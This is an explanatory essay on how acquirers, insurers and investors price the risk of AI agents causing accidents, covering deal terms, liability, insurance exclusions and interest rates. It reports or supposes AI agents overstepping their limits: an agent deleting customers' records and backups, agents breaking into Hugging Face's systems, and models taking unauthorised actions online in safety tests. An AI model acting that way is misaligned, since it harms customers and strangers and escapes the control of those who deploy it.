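Lattanzio and Taillard appear to have found that mergers are less likely to fail if the target's cybersecurity risk is low. They write this in the body of their paper, but in the abstract they write that mergers are less likely to fail if the target has "a weak cybersecurity risk profile". Their table supports the body, with a negative figure for low-risk targets under the heading "Withdrawn". A note on the same table defines the variable the other way round, with 1 meaning a completed deal. But the definitions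 elsewhere in the paper match the body, and so does their own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Cybersecurity Is a Growing Concern in M&A*, so the note and the abstract are probably mistakes.

On that reading, the odds of withdrawal were about a third lower when the target was low-risk. About 24% of all the deals failed, so this reduction would lower a typical deal's chance of failing to about 18%. The evidence is fairly weak, since the estimate is only twice its standard error and is less certain when low risk is defined as the lowest quarter or fifth. The result also doesn't show that inspectors found security problems, because deals also fail when regulators object or another bidder appears.

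Buyers of listed companies usually pay a premium over the market value of the target's shares. Lattanzio and Taillard found that low-risk buyers paid premiums about 3 to 4 percentage points higher than other buyers did. They suggest that these buyers expect fewer problems when combining the two companies' systems and can therefore afford to pay more. They found no significant link between the premium and the risk of the target, whose safety a buyer would be pricing.

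That doesn't prove that buyers ignored the target's risk, because the stock market may have lowered a risky target's price before the bid. Suppose a safe company is worth $1 billion and a riskier one with the same profits is worth $900 million, and a buyer pays 30% above market value for either. The safe company sells for $1.3 billion and the risky one for $1.17 billion. The risk lowers the sale price by $130 million but leaves the premium unchanged. Private agent companies have no market price to reflect such a discount, so their buyers have to estimate it themselves.

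Investors' reactions to the announcements also depended more on the buyer's cyber risk than on the target's. Lattanzio and Taillard found no significant effect of cyber risk over the whole period. After 2010, when US companies began to disclose more about cyber risk, the combined return of the buyer's and target's shares was about 1 percentage point higher if the buyer was low-risk, and after 2015 it was about 2.6 points higher. The target's own risk made no clear difference to the combined return in either period.

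The study also examined write-offs of goodwill, which is the part of the purchase price above the value of the target's identifiable net assets. Buyers write off goodwill when they conclude that a purchase is worth less than they thought. Low-risk buyers were 8 to 10 percentage points less likely to report a write-off within three years. For low-risk targets, a write-off was about 14 points less likely when low risk meant the lowest quarter or fifth. It was 20 points more likely when low risk meant the lowest third, but that estimate was too imprecise to be significant. Because the result for targets depends so much on the cutoff, it is weak evidence that buyers had overpaid for risky targets. Some write-offs may also have come from other acquisitions by the same buyer.

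Another study of US companies over the same years, *Merger and acquisition, firm-level cybersecurity risk, and research and development intensity* (2024), found that acquisitions were associated with higher cyber risk only when companies bought intangible assets. An agent company's value lies mostly in intangible assets such as code, data and customer contracts, so its buyer may face this higher risk.

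### Insurance and its AI exclusions

Instead of relying on the sellers to pay, a buyer can take out representations and warranties insurance, which pays if one of the sellers' statements proves false. Coverage for general statements usually lasts three years, longer than most escrows. The buyer bears the first part of any loss, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Lockton's *Transaction Liability Market Update 2025* puts the usual initial retention at 0.45% to 0.60% of the company's value, commonly falling to 0.30% to 0.40% later. For the $400 million start-up, the initial retention would be $1.8 million to $2.4 million.

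Sellers like this insurance because it can replace their own promise to pay. Lockton, an insurance broker, estimates that about 65% of the policies it arranged in 2024 and 2025 were for deals with no seller indemnity. In those deals, if a general representation is false and the sellers did not commit fraud, the buyer can claim only on the policy. The buyer then bears any loss the policy excludes.

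Claims are common enough to make the insurance useful. Buyers had made at least one claim on 19% of the policies that Lockton arranged in 2022, and about 36% of all the claims its clients had resolved led to a payment above the retention. About 3% of payments exceeded $25 million, but these accounted for 44% of the money paid. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to avoid a new kind of risk that could produce very large claims.

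AI exclusions were not yet standard by 2026, but Foley Hoag reports that they are "beginning to surface" and that insurers have started to carry out their own checks on a target's AI. Lockton says its clients' policies had few deal-specific exclusions in 2025. The AI exclusion it describes concerns copyright, particularly where a company has trained its own model on public data. A buyer could accept that exclusion and still be covered for false statements about an agent's unauthorised payments.

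Broader exclusions would be much more serious for an agent company. Fasken's *When AI meets RWI in M&A* warns that if the buyer's checks are incomplete, insurers may try to exclude all losses from the development, use or performance of the target's AI. Some insurers may adopt "absolute" exclusions for any claim connected with AI. Such an exclusion might remove a small part of the cover for a factory that uses AI to plan deliveries, but it could remove most of what the buyer of the invoice start-up wanted to insure.

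A loose definition of AI in the policy could also exclude losses from ordinary automation. If the start-up's payment software has a simple programming error, the buyer will want the policy to cover it even though an agent sent the instruction. Fasken expects insurers to be more willing to cover AI when sellers can document how they test, monitor and control it. The test records and logs that the inspectors requested can therefore help the buyer get cover as well as estimate the risk.

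Even a policy with no AI exclusion may not cover the start-up's two known problems. Insurers normally refuse to pay for anything the buyer's team knew about before closing, and the inspectors have written both problems down. The policy also pays only if one of the sellers' statements was false. If the sellers truthfully disclosed that the agent could delete records, and it deleted them a year later, no statement would have been false. The buyer needs to deal with known problems through the price, repairs or an indemnity, and use the insurance for problems its inspectors missed.

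### Who pays for a $200 million accident

Suppose the buyer of the invoice start-up takes $4.6 million off the price for the payment software. It also gets an indemnity for the deletion risk, limited to an escrow of 10% of the original $400 million price. Six months after closing, the agent deletes customers' accounting records and their backups, causing a $200 million loss. The escrow pays $40 million. If the insurance excludes AI, the buyer bears the other $160 million, which is 40% of the original price.

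Other terms would divide the loss differently:

| Terms for the deletion risk | Sellers pay | Insurer pays | Buyer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seller indemnity, and insurance excludes AI | $0 | $0 | $200 million |
| $40 million escrow, and insurance excludes AI | $40 million | $0 | $160 million |
| $40 million escrow, and an insurer agrees to cover a further $40 million | $40 million | $40 million | $120 million |
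| Full indemnity from sellers who can pay it | $200 million | $0 | $0 |

The same escrow would have covered a $30 million payment accident in full, if the indemnity had included such accidents. An escrow based on a percentage of the price can therefore more than cover ordinary problems and still be far too small for the worst one. The buyer should compare the escrow with the largest loss the agent's permissions allow.

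The escrow also ends too soon. At 1% a year, the chance of a deletion accident is about 1.5% during an 18-month escrow and almost 10% over ten years, so most of the risk comes after the sellers have received their money. The short period would matter much less if the buyer used the 18 months to remove the permission.

The escrow may cost the sellers more than the risk it covers. Its expected payout for the deletion risk is 1.5% of $40 million, or $600,000. Suppose the sellers could earn 10% a year on the $40 million elsewhere, but the escrow account pays 4%. Waiting 18 months would cost them about $3.6 million, six times the expected payout. They might prefer to take $2 million off the price and receive the rest at once. The buyer would be better off on average, but would have to cover an extra $38 million itself if the accident happened. A large buyer might accept that, but a small one that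 the loss could bankrupt should probably keep the escrow.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

An acquisition announcement may reveal little about these terms. In the largest recent purchase of an agent company, SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives the price, form of payment and expected timing, but no terms about safety. The sale took effect on 14 August, according to Autobound (2026).

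SpaceX filed the full contract, *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2026), with the SEC. Investors can check what Anysphere stated in it about its software and past incidents, whether any of those statements remain in force after the closing, and whether SpaceX can recover money from the former owners if the statements prove false. Most purchases of private start-ups have no such public document, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a buyer negotiated protection against accidents.

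SpaceX got some protection against unpleasant surprises by obtaining an option to buy Cursor in April, together with a partnership to train models. This let it work with Cursor for about two months before committing to the purchase, which is longer than many inspections last. A similar option would suit other buyers who want to see how an agent behaves in real use.

But Quartz (2026) reports that SpaceX would have paid $10 billion for the joint work if it had not bought Cursor. If that work had been worth nothing to SpaceX, buying would have cost only $50 billion more than leaving. A safety problem that reduced Cursor's value from $60 billion to $55 billion would then not have justified leaving, although it might have been a reason to renegotiate.

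Paying in shares also makes the sellers bear part of any later loss, but only a small part when the buyer is much larger than the company it buys. If SpaceX was worth $2 trillion, Cursor's former owners received about 3% of it. An accident that cost SpaceX $1 billion would then cost them about $30 million, if they had kept their shares. If they had instead received half of a smaller buyer, the same $1 billion loss would have cost them $500 million.

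### Hiring the team or licensing the technology

SpaceX bought the whole company, so Anysphere became a subsidiary and kept its contracts and debts. Anyone with a claim against Anysphere before the sale could still pursue it afterwards. A buyer that wants an agent company's engineers and technology without its past liabilities can instead hire the team and license the technology. The old company survives, and claims over what its agents did normally stay with it.

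Google made a deal of this kind in July 2025. It paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a coding agent developer, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Google took no stake in Windsurf, and Cognition, another such developer, bought the rest of the company a few days later. If Windsurf's agent had destroyed a customer's code the year before, the customer's claim would normally have been against Windsurf, which Cognition now owned.

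Yahoo also left liabilities behind, but it kept enough money to pay them. An agent company that has lost its best engineers and passed the licence fee to its investors may have almost nothing left to pay claims. Suppose the invoice start-up's buyer paid $300 million for a licence and the team, and the start-up kept $10 million and distributed the rest to its shareholders. Customers with $30 million in claims from an earlier accident could recover at most a third of their losses from the company, unless a court ordered the shareholders to return some of the money.

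The buyer can't always escape those claims. US courts may make a buyer pay a seller's debts if the deal was a merger in all but name, if the new business simply continues the old one, or if the two sides arranged the deal to cheat creditors. Victims can also sue the buyer over its own conduct. In August 2024 Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI and licensed its technology. The mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued both companies, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let claims over Google's alleged role in the product proceed. Those claims didn't depend on whether Google had bought Character.AI.

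A licence can also transfer the fault that caused the earlier harm. If the buyer licensed the invoice agent and left its permission to delete backups in place, the sellers would still face the old claims, but the buyer would be responsible for the next accident. The buyer would therefore need the same inspection as if it were buying the whole company, and might have more trouble getting an indemnity from a start-up with no staff and little cash.

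## Valuing a rare and very large loss

If the invoice start-up's agent deletes its customers' records, the buyer will bear most of the $200 million loss, so it has a strong reason to study the risk before signing. A leading developer's agents, however, could do more damage than the whole company is worth. Its share price could then understate the danger, either because investors underestimate how likely or how large the loss is, or because they judge it correctly but leave most of it out of their valuation, since other people would bear it.

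### When most of the loss falls on other people

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is $5 billion a year. Because of limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than the $100 billion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $0.5 billion a year.

The developer could halve the chance of the disaster with a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year, such as a large staff to approve the agents' riskiest actions:

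| Yearly figures | Society | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected loss with the safeguard | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Saving | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Saving minus the $1 billion cost | +$1.5 billion | −$0.75 billion |

At a required return of 10%, losing $0.75 billion a year reduces the company's value by $7.5 billion. Investors who knew all these figures would therefore pay less for the safer company, and better information about the risk would not change their minds.

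The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986. Lawyers call people and companies "judgment-proof" if they can't pay in full for the harm they do. When a judgment-proof company is liable for all the harm it causes, it takes too little care because it can't lose more than its assets. The problem is smaller when the company is liable only for negligence, because taking reasonable care then frees it from the whole claim. If legal claims were the only loss, the safeguard would pay for itself at a company worth $400 billion under the first rule and at one worth $200 billion under the second, but not at one worth $100 billion under either rule.

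By this reasoning, the largest developers have better incentives. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion at the start of December, so its shareholders could lose the full $1 trillion, and the safeguard would save them as much as it saved society. But in a bigger disaster, shareholders would again lose less than society. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the US alone about $16 trillion. A developer whose model helped somebody start another pandemic could pay only a fraction of that. The gap between what shareholders can lose and the harm to society is widest at small companies that rent a powerful model.

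Once a loss is big enough to bankrupt the company, shareholders have no financial reason to care how much bigger it gets, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues. Reducing the harm in the example from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save society $4 billion a year but wouldn't save shareholders anything.

Other industries have behaved much as Shavell predicted. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence from environmental hazards. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small US corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Judson Boomhower (2019) studied Texas oil and gas producers after the state required them to carry bonds that would pay for environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market at once, mostly small ones with poor environmental records, and groundwater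 contamination declined. An AI developer could likewise put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with few assets.

There is also an opposing effect. If a company spends money on precautions and then goes bankrupt, its victims have in effect paid for part of the precautions, because they would otherwise have received that money. This hardly matters for rare disasters. With the safeguard in place, the developer has a 0.25% chance of going bankrupt each year, so the effect is worth about $2.5 million a year, compared with the safeguard's $1 billion cost.

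Shareholders may also escape losses that the company could easily afford. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It asked for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that California's SB 53 limits its own penalties to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. Victims may still sue under other laws, but they might lose.

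Trout expects competition to do more to prevent accidents that harm customers than accidents that harm strangers, because customers can refuse to buy a product that might hurt them. For example, a company will lose sales if its agent pays the wrong supplier, but may lose none if the agent breaks into a stranger's servers during a test.

### Why investors may misjudge the loss

Shareholders' own part of the loss, $0.5 billion a year in the example, may also be missing from the price, because a yearly risk of 0.5% is hard to judge from a company's record. Suppose an investor thinks a developer's yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, and the developer then goes ten years without a disaster. The chance of this is 95% at the lower risk and 60% at the higher one, so the investor should still see a 39% chance that the higher figure is right.

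Real investors may relax much sooner. In a 2012 paper on neglected risks, the economists Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modelled investors who consider only the outcomes that come readily to mind and ignore unlikely ones. In the model, banks sell these investors securities that seem safe only because the investors ignore those outcomes. When bad news brings an ignored outcome to mind, investors rush to sell and the price collapses. American mortgage securities before 2008 fit this pattern, since many buyers had not seriously considered a nationwide fall in house prices.

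Terrorism insurance followed the same pattern. Before September 2001, insurers commonly covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging separately for it. Trout recounts that after the attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, they quickly limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and major construction projects stalled because lenders required that cover. If investors neglect the risk of agent accidents in the same way, the first disaster could cut the value of every agent company by much more than the damage it did.

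The danger can also grow while people worry less about it. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models an economy in which people let AI do more of their thinking after each period without a crisis. Their estimate of the risk falls, so they rely on AI even more, and the true risk rises until it exceeds the estimate. The result assumes that people learn only from crises that have happened. People who also tracked their dependence on AI would not necessarily grow more confident. The paper presents a theory without data, but customers who stop checking their agents' work after a quiet year would fit its model.

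A period without a disaster can mislead researchers too. In the early 1970s the Mexican peso was fixed to the dollar, yet peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. Investors' fear of a devaluation seemed unfounded until Mexico devalued the peso in August 1976. Similarly, a researcher who found that investors paid less for risky AI developers before any disaster had happened could wrongly attribute the lower price to needless fear.

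In theory, investors who spot an underpriced risk can help correct the price by betting on it, but a bet on a rare event loses money almost every year. Suppose a fund can spend $1 million a year on options that pay $100 million if a developer collapses. That price would be fair if the yearly chance of collapse were 1%, but the fund correctly believes it is 2%. On average the options pay back twice what they cost, yet the fund has an 82% chance of losing the full $1 million every year for ten years. Shleifer and Vishny argued in 1997 that clients tend to withdraw their money from a manager after losses like these, even if the strategy is sound. The fund may therefore close long before the options pay out.

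Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show that a higher chance of human extinction reduces the value of all payments due on the same date by the same proportion, because assets that pay out after extinction are worth nothing to anyone. If investors decide there is a 10% chance that humanity will be extinct by 2036, a government bond and a share that both pay out in that year each lose 10% of their value, and the ratio between their prices stays the same. Comparing a reckless developer's share price with a careful one's therefore won't reveal the risk that the reckless developer causes human extinction.

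### What real interest rates can show

The chance of extinction could still affect whether people prefer to have money now or later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, base a test on the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. They consider an AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and an AI that wipes out humanity. People who expected either would save less, because they would expect to be much richer soon or to be dead. Borrowers would then have to offer a higher real rate to attract savings.

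A textbook version of the argument is

r = ρ + δ + γ · g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the growth in what each person consumes. The constant γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, the formula gives these rates:

| What investors expect | Real interest rate |
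|---|---|
| 2% growth and no risk of extinction | 3% |
| 2% growth and a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction | 3.5% |
| 2% growth and a 10% yearly chance of extinction | 13% |
| 30% growth and no risk of extinction | 31% |

Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and interest rates with data from inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. When real rates there were higher, growth tended to be faster over the next 10 to 20 years. They caution that the observations overlap, so their charts contain less evidence than the number of points suggests.

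Rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an online post, where they concluded that either such powerful AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75% in March 2026. He said this was the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what investors would demand if they expected 30% growth soon.

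By August the rate was about 3%. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) reports that analysts attributed much of the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. A Reuters columnist suggested that bond markets might finally be adjusting to AI spending and its effects on the economy. Borrowing to build data centres pushes up interest rates whether or not anyone expects a catastrophe.

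The test can rule out a widespread belief that explosive growth or extinction is likely within a few years. It is much less informative about smaller risks. A 0.5% yearly chance of extinction amounts to a 14% chance over 30 years, but it adds only half a percentage point to the real rate in the formula.

Economists cannot explain movements of that size. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, studied four estimates of the long-run real interest rate, which have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The changes in these estimates over the three days around each major AI release add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. They found that news about government deficits accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

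Andrews and Farboodi also found a surprising fall in bond yields when they examined 30 major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

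Under a standard model, the average release cut either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or an economy of unlimited plenty, by 0.098 points. Both interpretations are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. The first would have removed about 1.5 points of expected growth during an AI boom. The second would mean that investors had started with a yearly chance of nearly 3%, unless other news kept raising it.

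The simple model may be wrong about who gains from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe debt falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in this kind of model, AI enriches people who own risky assets. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to be poorer, so they save more and the rate falls.

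Critics have other explanations. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that investors expect AI growth to improve the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, people might save more if they expected AI to produce treatments that money can't buy today.

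The type of release also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anybody can download. Investors could fear open models more because no developer can withdraw them, or could expect open models to spread the benefits of AI faster. The formula can't separate these explanations, since danger and prosperity both raise the rate.

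Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth would increase profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today. Fear of AI could also make AI shares more expensive. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that AI agents generated under Chen's direction, describes investors who buy AI shares as protection against an upheaval that takes away their income. If real investors do this, part of Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation could reflect fear of such an upheaval.

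### Disasters that markets do price

Investors put a price on some rare disasters, and catastrophe bonds are the clearest case. An insurer worried about a large hurricane sells a bond, and the investors' money goes into a separate account. Each year, the investors receive the interest the account earns plus a premium from the insurer. If a hurricane meets the bond's conditions, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back after a few years.

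Morton Lane and Olivier Mahul examined 250 of these bonds for the World Bank in 2008 and estimated that, over the long term, investors charge 2.69 times the expected loss. For a bond with a 2% yearly chance of losing everything, that comes to about 5.4% a year, so these investors do take rare disasters into account.

Investors have also bought bonds on risks with a shorter record. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds tied to pandemics, and in 2020 the bonds and related contracts paid out about $196 million because of COVID-19. The insurer Beazley sold the first cyber catastrophe bond, for $45 million, in January 2023.

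A bond on agent accidents would be harder to price than one on hurricanes. Hurricane modellers have more than a century of storms to work from, whereas agents are new and their risks can change with each release. Investors would also need a trigger that nobody could dispute, such as total insured losses from the failure of a single model. Most importantly, though, buyers of catastrophe bonds agree to bear a particular loss and pay in the money beforehand. They therefore have a reason to price all of that loss, whereas a developer's shareholders can ignore any harm beyond the value of their shares.

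A lack of past cases makes a rare loss hard to price, but not always impossible. Nuclear insurers had very little history to work from in the 1970s, when, according to Trout, they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government report estimated once in 20,000 years. With 100 reactors running, that is the difference between one incident every four years and one every 200. The two estimates may not have counted the same events, but Trout reports that the insurers' figure proved to be the right order of magnitude. Options traders have also reacted to AI. After ChatGPT's release, crash insurance on badly rated companies became relatively more expensive.

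### Insurers' retreat from AI

An insurer has to set a premium for any danger it covers, while a shareholder can ignore the danger without saying so. In 2026 many US insurers were preparing to refuse to cover AI risks. Acquisition insurers had only begun to add AI exclusions, but general liability insurers, whose policies pay when a business injures other people or damages their property, had gone further.

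The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for these policies that took effect on 1 January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and that state regulators had approved more than 80% of these requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a policyholder could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was involved. In July, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

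Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI don't always do so. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion. Many older policies still cover AI because nobody thought to mention it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI, reported in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from such cover, which they had not priced. Before 2001, insurers covered terrorism in much the same way.

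Developers can buy some insurance, but very little for their size. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, which is 0.024% of the $1.25 trillion valuation it later sought from investors. Specialist AI insurers capped cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer. If the invoice start-up bought a $50 million policy that covered the deletion accident, the insurer would pay a quarter of the $200 million loss.

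CSIS bases its explanation on a review by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank. The review found that generative AI failed three of nine tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. One problem is that insurers can't see how their customers use AI, so they can't tell careful companies from careless ones. Another is the size of the largest possible loss, because one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

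The second problem is that many customers can have accidents at once, which can stop an insurer from offering cover even if it knows the odds exactly. Suppose it sells 1,000 policies that each pay $50 million, and each customer has a 1% yearly chance of an accident. Its expected cost is $500 million a year. If the accidents are independent, it will get about ten claims in a typical year and almost never more than 20, so it needs about $1 billion available to pay them. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and a single fault in it causes every accident, the expected cost is still $500 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 billion in the other.

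Insurers may therefore exclude agents even if they don't think agents are very dangerous, because they can't estimate the risk or can't raise enough money to bear it. The exclusions leave more of any loss with the developer, its customers or the victims, and anyone valuing the developer has no insurer's price to use as a guide.

CSIS worries mainly that companies will avoid AI they can't insure. It recommends a national database of AI incidents, licensed inspectors, and preparations for a government scheme to cover catastrophic losses beyond what private insurers can bear. Such a scheme would make insurance easier to buy, but it would also move the largest losses to taxpayers, giving shareholders and insurers even less reason to price them.

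### Whether insurers can reduce the risk

Even if insurers cover AI, they may not make it safer. Insurance can encourage carelessness, because the insurer pays for accidents. Insurers can counteract this by inspecting customers, charging careful ones less, or refusing to cover those who ignore safety standards. Insurance makes AI safer only if these measures outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

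Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do little to reduce many AI risks, because insurers did little to improve cybersecurity. Few companies had to report attacks other than data breaches, so insurers lacked data. They relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and competition for customers discouraged closer inspection. So they set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers did not expect the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

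Insurers also had a cheaper way to limit claims than preventing attacks. They supplied lawyers who took charge after an incident and sometimes kept the findings out of writing, so that victims could not use them in court. This made it harder for anyone to learn from the attack. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers will do the same, except with risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to count.

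Trout, who works for AIUC but completed his research before joining it, accepts much of this history but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain protections, such as multifactor login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits them with making multifactor login standard. Testers can also try, quite cheaply, to make an AI system fail, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Such a figure helps an insurer estimate how often agents misbehave, though it doesn't show what the misbehaviour would cost.

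Trout also argues that rough prices are better than none. A premium based only on how widely a company uses its agents would not reward better safeguards, but it would rise as the company took on more risk. He expects insurers to be most useful against rare catastrophes, because a single claim could ruin them, which gives them a strong reason to study the danger. The record of nuclear insurance supports him, but insurers overlooked the dangers of terrorism and ransomware until the claims arrived. His explanation is that insurers price catastrophes well only when they know their policies cover them.

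Trout's conditions are demanding. The law would have to make clear who pays for AI catastrophes, preferably without requiring victims to prove negligence, and developers would have to disclose more about their safeguards and incidents. Developers could then form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, to cover one another and set common standards. If they did not, the government could require them to buy catastrophe cover. Trout would not let a developer meet that requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would be too dependent on its parent to refuse it anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives.

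The two sides agree that incident reporting needs to improve, and Trout accepts that the market won't work well without help from public policy. Liability law matters just as much, because a company has little reason to insure against claims nobody can bring. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) criticise the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs. The commenters think insurance probably won't work unless the law also holds companies liable.

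If the law made the $100 billion developer insure the full $1 trillion, a fair premium before the insurer's own costs would be $5 billion a year. The safeguard would halve that to $2.5 billion, so the developer would have good reason to spend $1 billion on it. A policy the size of OpenAI's, with a limit of $300 million, would have a fair premium of $1.5 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer only $750,000 a year, too little to justify spending $1 billion, even if the insurer had priced the risk perfectly.

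## Whether a price would change what developers do

Even an accurate price would make agents safer only if someone who controls a developer's spending gains when the price rises or loses when it falls, and expects safety work to affect the price. Lenders, directors, founders, shareholders and customers could each apply that pressure.

### From a price to a decision

A low share price affects a developer most when it needs to raise money. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion raises $50 billion by selling new shares, which gives the new investors 4.8% of the company. If worry about its agents first cuts its value to $950 billion, the same $50 billion gives them 5%. The existing owners lose $50 billion on paper, but the company can raise money almost as easily as before.

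Lenders may apply more pressure, because they get none of the extra profit from a successful model but can lose their money if the developer goes bankrupt. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing power and infrastructure at $417 billion. If Anthropic borrowed $100 billion towards them, one extra percentage point of interest would cost $1 billion a year.

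There is some evidence that safety failures make borrowing harder. Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, followed US companies after hackers had taken people's financial information. Compared with similar companies, their credit ratings were about a third of a notch lower in the year of the attack and three-quarters of a notch lower two years later. (One notch is the step from A to A−, for example.)

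A developer with plenty of cash can ignore lenders for a while, as Anthropic can after its share sale. Anthropic will probably need money again, since The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) forecasts that it will burn billions of dollars in its first years as a listed company. A private developer needs only a few willing investors, so if one fund asks awkward questions about safety, the developer can try another.

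The owners of a start-up have a more direct reason to care, because they may soon sell it. Inspectors estimated that the missing check on payees lowered the value of the $400 million invoice start-up by $4.6 million. If the owners had spent $1 million on the check two years earlier, they could have sold the company for $4.6 million more. But they would gain only if the buyer's inspectors would otherwise have found the flaw. If the owners thought the chance of that was below about 22%, they would do better to leave the flaw alone, considering only the sale price. They would also have to start the work two years before the sale, when they might not yet know they would sell.

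Shareholders who want more safety work could try to vote for it, but at Anthropic the founders would almost certainly outvote them with the single share they hold. Lichtenberg describes one exception, which is that if most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the public vote. Such control is common in the industry. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares.

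Giving shareholders more power would not necessarily improve safety, though. In the example of the $100 billion developer, the safeguard saved society money but made the shares less valuable, so shareholders who cared only about their returns would vote against it. Founders who control the company could protect the safeguard from such a vote, or they could block it themselves.

Customers can act before an accident by refusing to buy without proof of safety. Tomei and colleagues point to the US Department of Defense, whose suppliers must meet one of three levels of cybersecurity and have their compliance verified. A bank could refuse to give an agent access to payments until an outside tester had tried to misuse it. A small customer has less bargaining power, and no customer has much reason to ask about harm to strangers. A large customer can even ask for fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon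 did with Anthropic.

### Pay and oversight after an attack

Directors can also change how they pay and supervise managers. Kamiya and colleagues studied this in 307 cyberattacks on 224 US companies between 2005 and 2017. For attacks in which financial information was stolen, they compared each company's policies in the three years before and after the attack with those of a similar company that was not attacked.

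Boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor company-wide risk explicitly. They also changed the mix of the chief executive's pay, although the total did not change significantly. As a share of total pay, bonuses fell by 5 percentage points and stock options by 6.6, while restricted shares, which an executive can't sell for a set time, rose by 10.4.

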